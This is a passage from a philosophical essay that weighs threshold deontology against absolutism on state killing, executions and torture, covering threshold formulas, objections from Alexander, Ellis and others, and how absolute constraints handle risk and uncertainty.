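Carlson thinks the analogy with speed limits is dubious, and the random executions suggest one reason. They are much worse than a higher speed limit, apparently because the state kills people and intends to. Norcross also considers whether killing is worse than letting die. If it is only, say, a hundred times worse, then whatever amount of convenience justifies letting one person die, a hundred times as much would justify killing one. If killing is worse than letting any number of people die, then nobody may kill one person even to save everyone else on Earth. In his example, a bomb will destroy all life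 unless Jane shoots Dick, who has wandered into a park where the trigger is set to detect people. Norcross thinks she clearly should shoot.

Some absolutists would say that Jane must not. A threshold deontologist can agree with Norcross about Jane but disagree about headaches. She can hold that the constraint against killing stops applying when enough lives are at stake, but never for convenience, however many people would enjoy it. She must then explain why convenience can justify deaths on the roads but never a killing. But Norcross was writing for consequentialists, and he accepts that a deontologist could refuse to kill anyone to cure headaches.

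The official figures may not carry over from one kind of risk to another. EPA reports that people value safety differently depending on whether they chose a risk and can control it, though studies disagree about how much and in which direction. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding serious harm takes priority over providing benefits, because serious injuries prevent people from pursuing most of their other aims. He points out that American safety rules often demand more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. Figures based on wages for dangerous jobs may therefore not settle how clean the air should be, and they certainly don't settle when a state may execute someone.

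If a life's value is finite, however, absolutists lose one common reason for saying that the state may never execute anyone, which is that every life has infinite value. They can still appeal to dignity as a status, to the rule against intending a death, or to what a killer owes his victim, and none of these depends on how much life the victim loses. Killing a man who has one minute left to live is still murder, even if Davis is right that the minute is worth much less than ten years. But absolutists then have to explain why no number of murders prevented could ever justify one execution, and they can no longer answer that the prisoner's death would be an infinite loss.

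## The case for a high but finite threshold

Threshold deontologists agree with absolutists that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. But they think a government may hang an innocent man if that is the only way to prevent a million deaths. Most people would agree with them about both cases, but threshold deontologists have found it hard to say where between five lives and a million the answer changes.

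### Duties that can give way

The British philosopher W. D. Ross laid the groundwork for the view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for harm they have done, helping others and not injuring them. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each is a real reason to act but a weightier duty can override it. He held that the duty not to injure is usually weightier than the duty to help, so it is generally wrong to kill one person to keep another alive.

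Ross denied that a slightly better outcome is enough to override a duty. Suppose that keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for someone else. He thought only a much bigger difference would justify breaking the promise. He took a similar view of punishment. The state has a duty not to punish the innocent, but he allowed that it might be right to punish an innocent man "that the whole nation perish not". Anscombe objected to this kind of allowance.

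In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick left open whether people may violate constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. The philosopher Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, quotes a later remark in which Nozick said he had imagined an abrupt change at the point of catastrophe, not a smooth one.

Nozick left a gap in his argument by avoiding the question. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), the American philosopher Richard Arneson accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". If people are not just resources for one another, it may follow that nobody may sacrifice a person for an ordinary gain, but Nozick needs a further argument to show that nobody may sacrifice her to save a city.

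The American legal philosopher Michael Moore openly defended thresholds in a 1989 article on torture. The legal scholar Larry Alexander notes in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that Moore's view permits killing or torturing an innocent person once enough lives are at stake, and may even require it. Moore compared the constraint to a dam, which holds back rising water until the water reaches the top. Cook (2017) discusses this comparison in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*. Moore thought that interrogators would almost never face a case serious enough to justify torturing an innocent person, and he wanted the ban to be as firm as an absolutist's in every other case.

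The philosopher Shelly Kagan separates whether there is a constraint from whether it has a threshold. He classifies anyone who accepts a constraint as a deontologist. Among deontologists, moderates think enough good could override the constraint, while absolutists think no amount could.

### Writing the threshold as a formula

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina try to make constraints precise enough for economists to use. They propose that a policy that infringes a constraint must meet a threshold, expressed as a mathematical function, as well as pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

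The simplest function permits killing n people to save m if m − n exceeds a fixed number T. If T is 99, killing one person is permissible only if it saves at least 101.

Another function, the ratio rule, requires m to exceed k times n. If k is 100, killing one person requires saving at least 101 under both this rule and the surplus rule. Killing ten requires saving at least 110 under the surplus rule and at least 1,001 under the ratio rule.

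The multiplier can also vary with the kind of killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "sliding scale threshold deontology", and points out that it should take less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. For killings of people, illustrative multipliers might be 100 if the killer intends the death and the victim would otherwise have lived, 20 if the death is a side effect, 2 if the victim is about to die anyway, and 1 if the victim has agreed to die. In their work on terrorism, Zamir and Medina consider how culpable the aggressor is, whether the people killed were already doomed, and how likely the attack is, though a probability threshold raises its own problems.

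Suppose a forest fire is about to kill 500 people in a town, and officials can stop it only by opening a dam, which will drown ten hikers in the valley below. The surplus rule permits them to open the dam because the surplus is 490. The ratio rule forbids it because 500 is less than the required 1,000. The sliding scale permits it because the hikers' deaths are a side effect, so officials need to save more than 200 people. Now suppose instead that an arsonist will burn the town unless officials shoot the ten hikers. The surplus and ratio rules give the same answers as before, but the sliding scale now forbids the killings.

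The surplus rule is awkward because whether it permits a killing can depend on which other killings are counted with it. Suppose there are ten separate emergencies, and in each of them officials can save 50 people by killing one. If each killing is judged separately, it is forbidden, because the surplus is only 49. But if all ten are judged together, officials kill ten people and save 500, and the surplus of 490 is large enough to permit them all. The ratio rule forbids the killings however they are grouped, because the ratio is always 50 to 1. This matters for executions because a state can judge each one separately or judge the whole practice.

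But a fixed ratio can also give the wrong answer when the numbers are very large. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, imagines someone who thinks that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If an atomic bomb would kill ten million innocent people but save the human race of seven billion, the ratio is only 700 to 1, so the rule would forbid the bomb and humanity would die out. Wonnell thinks no linear rule can fit both the judgement about the ten people and the judgement that the bomb is justified.

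His example isn't quite a fair test of the sliding scale, because the ten million people belong to the human race and would presumably die anyway, which lowers the multiplier. But even if they lived somewhere safe, most people who accept thresholds would probably still want humanity to survive, so the multiplier would have to fall as the number of victims rises. A fixed surplus is too permissive when the number of victims is large. If the required surplus were 10,000 lives, it would permit killing ten million people to save 10,010,001.

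These formulas count only lives. The philosopher Samantha Brennan, whose proposal Cook discusses, thinks that a harm counts towards the threshold only if it is serious enough, and that at least one beneficiary must have as much at stake as the victim. On her view, preventing headaches could not justify a killing, however many headaches there were. Cook objects that the rule has strange results. It would forbid removing one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs, because none of the million stands to lose as much as an arm. But if removing the arm would also save another person's arm, the million thumbs could count towards the threshold.

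Zamir and Medina give lives lexical priority over money. If they are right, any money a state saved by executing prisoners instead of keeping them in prison would do nothing to justify the executions, though any murders the executions prevented might.

### One more person in danger

Alexander thinks any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold for torturing an innocent person is a thousand lives, it is hard to say why it isn't nine hundred or two thousand. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore describes the worry that deontologists, desperate to escape counterexamples, add thresholds that are alien to their theory.

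Alexander also argues that thresholds lead to absurd results in particular cases. His examples concern torture, but most of them apply to killing as well. Suppose the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages near a bomb, and the police are holding his mother, who had no part in the plot. They expect him to give in if they torture her, but the threshold forbids it because only 99 lives are at stake. A man in a wheelchair is not far away and would survive the explosion, perhaps with injuries. The police trick him into moving closer to the bomb. Because 100 lives are now at stake, they may torture the mother. The terrorist gives in and everyone survives, including the man in the wheelchair, who has also escaped the risk of injury.

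Cook replies that the police wronged the man by using him to make the torture permissible. A hundred lives are just enough to justify the torture, so they can't also justify tricking him. This is a good answer to what the police did, but it doesn't cover a case where the man wheels himself there by accident. The police have then done nothing wrong, and putting one more person in danger has still made a forbidden torture permissible.

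Something similar happens in any theory that counts lives. A consequentialist sees nothing to gain from killing one person to save one, but thinks it right to kill one to save two. Alexander's case is disturbing because a great deal seems to change at the line. If Moore's dam analogy is correct, the mother's right not to be tortured has its full force when there are 99 hostages and none when there are 100. If the police instead have to weigh her right against the hostages' lives, the right is equally strong in both cases, but 100 lives are just enough to outweigh it and 99 are not quite enough.

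Weighing also helps with another of Alexander's cases. The police begin torturing the terrorist's mother to save 100 hostages, and her son tells them where to find one hostage. Now only 99 lives are at stake, so it seems the police must stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook answers that the police should judge the torture as a whole and continue until everyone is safe. But he also says that if the terrorist stops talking after fifty hostages, the torture was never permissible, which doesn't help police who have to decide before they know whether he will stop. It seems better to compare the lives still at stake with the suffering still to come. If half the torture is over, perhaps fifty lives are enough to justify the rest.

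In Alexander's remaining case, the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they don't know whether torturing one will be enough. Saving 100 lives can justify torturing one person but not two, so Alexander asks whose rights the police have violated. Cook suggests that, if torturing one would have been enough, the police have committed a single wrong, done to neither of them in particular. This is odd for a deontologist to say, since constraints are supposed to protect particular people. It would be more natural to say that the police wronged both, because they made one decision to torture two people and saving 100 lives did not justify it.

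### Where the number comes from

Ellis thinks deontologists have no way to do this weighing. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. "Act 1" is murdering one person to save one, "Act 2" is murdering one to save two, and so on up to "Act 400". A threshold deontologist says Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. She therefore has to explain what makes the consequences bad enough, and Ellis knows of no serious attempt to do so.

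Ellis argues that there can't be one, because the things to be weighed are incommensurable. Deontologists think murder is wrong in itself, while saving the hostages matters because of its consequences. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Speed limits exist to protect life and limb, so people can ask whether speeding on an empty road would serve the same purpose. They may disagree, but they know what would be relevant. Deontologists don't think the rule against murder exists to serve a purpose of that kind.

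Ross thought that no formula will decide such conflicts and that people have to use their judgement. Ellis calls this sort of appeal to judgement little more than bluff. He argues that judgement has to be based on something, and he can't see what anyone could learn about saving 27 people that would show Act 27 to be the first permissible murder.

A more popular reply is that the boundary is vague. Moore pointed out that heaps exist even though people don't know how many stones make one. Nobody can say exactly where red becomes orange either, and this does no harm. Ellis answers that the comparison with colours fails. People agree about which shades are clearly red and which are clearly orange, and their agreement settles how to use the words, but it can't settle what is right, because a person has to be able to think that her whole society is wrong. If everybody agreed on fifty lives but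 nobody could say why, Ellis writes, it would be "an utterly bizarre mystery". Saying that the change happens somewhere between 50 and 60 doesn't help, because the range also needs a justification.

Cook accepts that the two kinds of consideration are incommensurable but thinks that agreement is enough to set a threshold. He proposes a range, in which murdering one person is forbidden if it would save fewer than 50, optional from 50 to 100, and required above that. He would set the ends of the range by averaging people's considered judgements within each culture. This would be a good way to find out what a culture believes, but Cook would seem to have no way of saying a culture was mistaken if it came to believe that saving two people justified a murder. He replies that people can revise their judgements, but they still need reasons to revise them.

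Ellis's argument may prove too much. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a child drowning on the way. Most deontologists think there is something intrinsically wrong with breaking a promise, yet nobody finds it hard to see that the child matters more. If an intrinsic wrong could never be compared with consequences, this case would be as puzzling as Act 27. In *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, Lawlor (2009) denies that a threshold has to be arbitrary, or that there is any problem in deriving right and wrong from properties that come in degrees. He was replying to Norcross, who had argued that consequentialists should do without the ideas of right and wrong.

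People can compare a wrong with its consequences, but nobody has shown how to derive a number from the comparison. Nagel gave fifty innocent lives as an example of an evil large enough to override the prohibition on murder, but he didn't argue for that figure, and it is hard to see how he could have defended it against someone who preferred five hundred. This vagueness is harmless when the lives at stake are clearly far too few or more than enough, but it is a serious problem for a government whose decision falls in between.

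Wonnell warns that officials could abuse the uncertainty, because they can choose both which acts count as violations and how much good it takes to justify them. The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that enough deterrence could justify executions even to deontologists who accept an override. Carol Steiker denies this in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*.

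Ellis's own solution is to treat morality more like law. Legislators decide roughly where a limit should go based on their aims, and can choose an exact point within that range arbitrarily, as they do with speed limits. This gives up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves, so few deontologists will want it as a theory of morality. But a government could use the method to fix a number before any emergency arose, which would leave officials less room to invent one that suited them.

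### Consequentialism with a delay

If enough good can justify a murder, threshold deontology may look like consequentialism that applies only when the stakes are high enough. The philosopher Saul Smilansky imagines that punishing an innocent person is the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a major city. He thinks the punishment might be right, but that nobody could carry it out as a deontologist. In his view, people who believe in thresholds are pluralists, who care about both constraints and consequences. Kagan would still call them deontologists. The two disagree mostly about what the word "deontologist" covers, since they can agree about what to do.

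The charge has more force against the version of the view that counts only consequences once the threshold is passed. If killing one innocent person would save a city of a million, that version also permits killing a second to save three more people. Someone who weighs each killing separately can say that the first is justified and the second is not, because three lives are far below the threshold.

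That answer may lead back to consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sliding scale may permit exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism in which agents give extra weight to what they do themselves. But that form would be very unusual, because it would still forbid A to kill B to stop W from killing three people, and most consequentialists reject that prohibition. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling defend deontology as Ross did, by arguing that what is right is independent of what is good. Someone can believe this and still accept that a great enough good sometimes decides what she should do.

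The views also differ about what a person should feel and do afterwards. Ross thought a person who rightly breaks a promise in order to help someone in distress should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up somehow to the person she let down. Cook likewise says that someone who tortures one innocent person to save a whole city from torture does the right thing but still wrongs his victim, and owes her an apology or some other amends. A plain consequentialist might recommend an apology if it would do some good, but wouldn't think the victim had a special claim to one.

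Killing is harder to make amends for than wrongs that leave the victim alive. The state can compensate the victim's family and publicly admit what it did, but it can't compensate the person it killed. This gives a threshold deontologist a reason to set a higher threshold for killing than for those other wrongs.

### The lines absolutists draw

Absolutists avoid some of these objections. They don't set a threshold, so they don't have to answer Ellis's question about where the number came from, and nobody can accuse them of becoming consequentialists once the stakes are high enough. But they do need to say who is innocent and what counts as intending a death, and both ideas are vague in borderline cases. For example, it is hard to say whether a soldier who has dropped his rifle but not yet raised his hands counts as innocent, or whether a civilian who drives ammunition to the front does.

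Alexander's wheelchair trick has a counterpart here. Suppose the police may not kill a harmless bystander, but may shoot someone who is about to kill others. They could trick the bystander into aiming a loaded gun that he believes is a toy, and then shoot him. An absolutist would say the police wronged him by tricking him, which is what Cook says about the man in the wheelchair. But if the bystander picks up the gun by accident, one new fact has again made a forbidden killing permissible.

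An absolutist can reply that intention and innocence matter in themselves, whereas the hundredth hostage is just like the ninety-ninth. Ellis thinks it is false, but not absurd, to say that a fetus becomes a person at a precise moment we can't identify. He finds the idea of an undiscovered reason for setting the threshold at 27 lives much stranger. This does give absolutists some advantage, since they can explain what their lines are meant to track.

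If a threshold comes from weighing reasons, the reasons on each side are almost equal near it, so a small mistake about its position isn't a large moral mistake. A mistake about where an absolutist's line falls can matter far more, because a million lives may depend on whether an official would be aiming at one man's death or only foreseeing it. Absolutists who reject thresholds as arbitrary have to explain why they can accept an unclear boundary between aiming at a death and foreseeing it.

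## Whether an infinite weight can cope with risk

A jury may be 96% sure that a defendant is the murderer. An absolutist who thinks the state may execute murderers, but never the innocent, has to say whether 96% is enough to allow an execution. Anyone who gives killing infinite weight has a more general version of this problem, because almost everything people do carries some small chance of killing someone.

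### Multiplying by infinity

Decision theorists usually compare risky options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a wrongful killing has a finite weight of 1,000 lives. A 1% chance of committing one then has a weight of 10 lives, so a person may run that risk to save more than ten people. A one-in-a-billion chance has a weight of a millionth of a life, which a driver can ignore.

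If a life has infinite weight, multiplying that weight by any nonzero probability of killing someone also gives an infinite result, so a one-in-a-billion chance counts for as much as a certainty. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that all acts with any risk then have the same value, so they are all equally permissible. Driving carefully to work, which carries a small risk of killing someone, would be no better than running down a pedestrian on purpose.

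Expected values can also be undefined. Some models assign infinite positive value to fulfilling a duty and infinite negative value to violating one. Tarsney notes that nearly every option has some chance of doing each, so its expected value is ∞ + (−∞).

This refutes the combination of infinite disvalue with expected-value reasoning, but not absolutism itself, since an absolutist can refuse to put killings into such a calculation. She then needs another way to decide which risks people may take.

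Lexical priority avoids the undefined sums. The agent first compares options by the expected number of people she will kill, which is finite, so the careful driver does better than the murderer. But suppose a doctor can drive a vaccine to a town and save a thousand people, with a two-in-a-billion chance of killing a pedestrian. If she stays at home, her chance of accidentally killing someone is one in a billion. Lexical priority requires her to stay at home, even if the vaccine would save a million. The lives she could save would matter only if the two chances were exactly equal, which they almost never are. Kagan, quoted by Barrington, wrote that people who reasoned like this would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

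### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) gives the best-known example of the problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down different paths on a mountain. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a separate group of ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier above it. A woman with a sniper rifle believes that she ought to kill someone who is trying to murder others, but must never kill someone who endangers them by an innocent mistake. She can't tell whether either skier means to kill. Both have the same chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent.

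Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules for someone who can save twenty people only by killing two skiers who may be innocent. One rule is to refuse any risk of killing an innocent person. She would then have to let all twenty people die even if the chance that either skier was innocent was one in a million. By the same rule, she could never drive a friend to the airport, and no court could punish anyone. An absolute duty to keep promises would be just as paralysing, because anything she does might break a promise she has forgotten.

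She could instead say that the prohibition applies only when she is certain. But people are almost never completely certain of anything, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply. Even if she were 99.9% sure that a skier was innocent, she could shoot him, provided enough lives depended on it.

The remaining option is a cut-off for the chance of innocence. She may shoot if the chance is below the cut-off and the benefits are large enough, but no benefit can justify shooting if the chance is above it. This sounds sensible, though it is hard to say why the cut-off should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%, just as Ellis found it hard to say why a threshold should be 27 lives.

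A cut-off can also permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose the cut-off is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. She may shoot either skier alone. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so if she shoots both, the chance that she kills at least one innocent person is 7.84%, which is above the cut-off.

Some pairs of acts are right individually but wrong together. In Huemer's example, a bomb disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but it will explode if she cuts both. Cutting the blue wire changes what happens when she cuts the red one, whereas shooting one skier changes nothing about the other, neither his innocence nor the number of people below him. If each shot is right whether or not the shooter fires the other, it is hard to see how firing both could be wrong.

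The sniper might answer that she judges each shot separately, never the pair. But suppose she could kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 7.84% risk, so the rule would forbid it. Hardly anyone will believe that she may kill the skiers with two bullets but not with one.

A finite weight gives the same answer however many bullets she uses. If killing an innocent person counts as much as losing 100 lives, a 4% chance of doing so counts as much as losing 4, and each shot saves ten people. Shooting both skiers counts as much as losing 8 lives and saves twenty. Huemer recommends this method, which fits Ross's kind of deontology as well as utilitarianism.

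Not every threshold deontologist can use it. One who thinks the constraint works like Moore's dam, keeping its full force until enough lives are at stake, also has to say how likely a killing must be before the constraint applies. Lee-Stronach (2018) says in *Morality Under Risk* that Jackson and Smith later extended their argument to deontologists who let enough good override a constraint.

### A hundred verdicts

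Courts have the skier problem on a larger scale. Suppose a state never punishes anyone whose chance of being innocent is above 5%. It convicts 100 people, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. (The 4% is an assumption, not a measured rate of wrongful death sentences.) Each punishment is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of the 100 people is innocent is 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98%. On average, four of them would be innocent. If the state treats its punishments as a single policy, the risk of punishing an innocent person is far above 5%.

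Raising the standard of proof doesn't help much. Huemer considers a policy of punishing only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5%, that is one in 20,000. If a million convictions each carry that risk, about 50 of the people convicted will be innocent. To keep the total risk below 5%, the chance of innocence in each case would have to be no more than about one in 20 million, and hardly any evidence is that good.

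Huemer observes that if each jury counts only the risks it has taken itself, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A new jury could convict at 95% certainty, while a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%. If juries have to count each other's convictions as well, the standard rises with every trial in the country.

Patrick Hawley suggested in 2008 that an absolutist should first rule out every option whose risk is above the cut-off and then choose the best of the rest. The sniper could then shoot one skier but not the other, and would have to let ten people die. Lee-Stronach objects that the agent sometimes can't deal with just one of the people at risk. The rule does badly even when the agent can, since a court with 100 defendants could punish only one of them. Punishing any two would carry a 7.84% risk of punishing someone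 innocent, which is above the cut-off.

### Risks to different people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that these totals don't matter. On their view, a constraint protects individuals, so the sniper should consider how likely she is to wrong each skier, which is 4%. Neither skier has a 7.84% chance of being wronged, so neither can complain about a risk of that size. In the same way, each of the 100 defendants can complain only about his own 4% risk, not the combined 98%. This fits well with the idea that wrongs to different people can't be added together.

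The reply doesn't help when all the risks fall on the same person. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing its own drug. If each drug has a 4% chance of harming her, each is below a 5% cut-off, but taking all three carries an 11.5% risk. The cut-off would therefore allow the doctor to give her any one of the drugs but not the full treatment. This difficulty doesn't arise for executions, since the state can execute a person only once.

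Huemer's other objection is more serious. Suppose the rule is never to expose any one person to more than a 10% risk of having his rights violated. Joe is fighting a just war and can end it in any of three ways, each of which will save many times more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and otherwise all are combatants. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

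The rule forbids shooting the brother, because his risk is above 10%. It allows the missile, because each person in the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being in the one that Joe destroys. If those were Joe's only two choices, he would have to fire the missile. The rule would also allow Norcross's law for executing two randomly chosen voters, since each voter's risk is tiny.

A defender could change the rule so that it concerns the people Joe actually kills. Everyone the missile kills is certain to be innocent, so the revised rule forbids it. Each person a court punishes has a 4% chance of being innocent, so the rule still allows the hundred punishments. But it also still requires Joe to bomb the building instead of shooting the brother, even though the bomb kills 50 innocent people on average and the bullet kills about a tenth of one.

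### New rules for absolutists

Other philosophers have tried to give absolutists a better decision rule. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, starts by listing what such a rule should do. It should permit some risks of violating a constraint and forbid others, even when the violation isn't certain. It should give the same verdict on the same acts, whether someone describes them one by one or as a single plan. And when two acts do equal good, it should permit only the less wrongful one.

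He proves that no rule can do all this if it judges each act on its own against a fixed limit, whether the limit applies to the probability of a violation, the expected number of violations or some other measure of risk. In the skiers example, such a rule gives different verdicts on the same acts. It also fails when every option is over the limit. If an agent must choose between a 30% and a 60% chance of killing someone, a 5% limit forbids both and gives her no reason to prefer the smaller risk.

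Lexical rankings can meet his conditions because they compare options with each other. But they meet only in a weak sense the condition that some risks be permitted. The agent may take a risk only when no other option carries a smaller one, so the doctor with the vaccine still has to stay at home.

One remedy is for absolutists to treat sufficiently small chances of violating a duty as zero, which would let the doctor deliver her vaccine. Barrington says the philosophers who favor this include Adam Bjorndahl, Alex John London and Kevin Zollman, who brought Kant's distinction between dignity and price into decision theory in 2017.

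Barrington replies with a story about two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile. Both missiles have a 0.4% chance of going astray and hitting civilians, and both commanders ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. Boris is not allowed to fire, because 0.4% is too high to ignore, but Doris is, because she can ignore each of her two possibilities. Doris could ignore even a 40% chance of disaster if it were divided evenly among 200 buildings, each with a different number of people inside.

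Lee-Stronach shows that a rule can also meet his conditions by keeping ordinary expected value but capping how much good can count. Suppose killing an innocent person scores −1,000, while saving one person scores 1, saving 100 scores about 63, and the score approaches but never exceeds 100 as the number rises. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then always wrong. A 5% risk of killing one scores −50, and saving 69 people is just enough to justify it, but no number of lives saved can justify a risk of 10% or more.

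This captures what many absolutists believe, but it needs a reason for the ceiling. Lee-Stronach suggests that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing certain wrongs to achieve it. On this view, if a surgeon saves five patients by murdering a sixth, the good he does counts for little or nothing in his favour. That is plausible as a judgment of the surgeon, but harder to believe about the five patients, because their lives matter just as much to them however he saved them.

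The ceiling also distorts choices in which nobody risks killing anyone. On the scores above, saving 1,000 people for certain is better than a 99.99% chance of saving a billion, because 1,000 lives are so close to the ceiling. Barrington imagines the president of a charity who will save five million people by going to work. He can drive an ordinary car, or pay $1 more for one that removes carbon from the air and so saves one more life. On this view, he should choose the ordinary car, because one life on top of five million is worth less than $1.

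Barrington adapted that case from *Absolutism and its Limits* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, 2023), which discusses ceilings on the value of trivial goods. Hawthorne and colleagues consider it untenable to make lives infinitely more important than minor ailments, because then no number of ailments could outweigh even the slightest risk to a life. A ceiling on the value of curing ailments looks more promising, since it would let people run a small risk of death to cure enough of Norcross's headaches, but never accept a certain death to cure them. But Hawthorne and colleagues argue that the ceiling causes many other problems.

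A ceiling doesn't settle the case of the hundred verdicts either. A single punishment with a 4% chance of innocence scores −40, which enough good could outweigh. A hundred of them score −4,000, and the good they do together can't score more than 100. So the state may carry out any one of these punishments if it does enough good, but not all hundred. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the method needs a principled account of whether to judge single acts or whole sequences.

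In Barrington's own proposal, the agent first discards every option that does too badly, on average, at upholding her duties, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value. The president can now pay the extra dollar, because the value of lives has no upper bound. But if the first-stage limit is fixed, Lee-Stronach's proof applies to it.

Tarsney tries to defend the cut-off by explaining where it comes from. He starts with two tickets for a coin toss. One pays $1 on heads, and the other pays $2 on tails. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second has any chance of paying $2. The second ticket stochastically dominates the first, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Nobody has a good reason to choose a dominated option.

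He then imagines a man with tickets to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. When the chance that he promised is 50%, both options have a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, but only painting is certain to be worth at least 5. Painting therefore dominates, and he must paint. When the chance is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting only 49%, so painting no longer dominates. The cut-off is 50%, however bad it is to break a promise.

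This is an ingenious answer to the charge that cut-offs are arbitrary. But 50% is far too lax for a judge, who shouldn't punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney agrees, since he treats 50% as the most anyone could allow and leaves it to absolutists to find grounds for a stricter limit.

In the case of the two skiers, Tarsney argues that absolutists should apply the cut-off to each choice, never to combinations of choices. A sniper who kills both skiers with one bullet has still made two choices, because she could have spared either of them. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she has a single choice, and the risks add up. So she may kill both with one bullet only if she could also have shot them separately, a result he admits is extremely counterintuitive.

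### What officials know and intend

Tarsney thinks any absolutist who permits some risks must accept something equally strange. He starts with a person who runs a 1% risk of killing someone innocent to save ten people. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do it, at different times and places, though the chance that at least one innocent person will die is then about 99.996%. If they may, one person may do it a thousand times during her life. She may also do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons, a master button that works them all, or the master button when there are no others. That case differs little from one in which she knows that exactly ten of her thousand targets are innocent, which in turn differs little from one in which she knows their names. She is then killing ten people she knows are innocent to save 10,000.

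An absolutist has to reject one of these steps. Tarsney thinks the least implausible one to reject is the step where the separate buttons disappear. For courts, rejecting the last step seems better. Until a court knows which convictions are mistaken, it can consistently believe that each person it has convicted is guilty and still expect to have made about four mistakes in every hundred. In the same way, an author can believe every sentence in her book and still expect it to contain an error. But if new evidence shows which four people are innocent, the court has to release them, however much good punishing them would do. Many people who accept that courts make mistakes hold this view.

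Huemer doubts that the distinction can hold. He thinks that if it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it would seem wrong to set up a system that one knows will punish some. An absolutist can answer that the system doesn't single out anyone for punishment despite their innocence. She can also borrow a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people may expose someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Everyone runs some risk of a wrongful conviction and in return gets the protection of the courts. This is a better defence of prisons than of executions, because a prison can release an innocent person when the mistake is discovered.

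Tarsney objects that, if knowing the victims' names makes the difference, a person may kill the innocent as long as she avoids finding out who they are. A rule against knowingly punishing the innocent therefore needs a second rule against ignoring evidence. The second rule can't be absolute, because a court could always look for one more witness and must eventually weigh the value of searching further against the cost.

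The word "knowingly" is also a problem. Suppose a governor thinks it 90% likely that a condemned man is innocent. He doesn't know it, but he plainly shouldn't let the execution go ahead. If the absolute rule covers this case, it needs a probability cut-off after all. If it doesn't, the prisoner has to rely on some other rule about risk, perhaps one that a large enough benefit could override.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, offers a way to understand these two kinds of rule. He imagines a farmer who could save time by driving his truck across fields where children often run about, too small for him to see from the cab. The farmer must not do it, even if the truck is carrying food to a famine. During the harvest, when the children are strictly forbidden to play there, he may drive across, and perhaps must. So probabilities matter, but Tenenbaum denies that we should weigh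 a risk by multiplying the badness of a killing by its probability. In his view, moral rules apply mainly to what people intentionally do, and a change in the risk changes what they are doing. An absolutist could therefore keep an absolute rule against killing and have a separate, non-absolute rule against endangering people.

An absolutist may hope to avoid probabilities altogether by judging acts by their intentions. A pilot who bombs a military target can be sure that he doesn't intend to kill civilians, even if he can't be sure that none will die. The absolutist could then refuse to take even the slightest risk of intentionally killing an innocent person and still live a normal life.

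Huemer first answers that people may have intentions they are unaware of, though he allows that the rule could be limited to conscious ones. His main answer is that someone can be sure he intends to kill a man without being sure the man is innocent. The absolutist might reply that killing is wrong only when the victim's innocence is part of what the killer intends. But then a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrendering has a defence. He can say that he didn't care whether the people below were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn him, the absolutist has to say that it is wrong to kill people intentionally when there is good reason to think they are innocent. She must then say how good the reason has to be, which again means choosing a probability.

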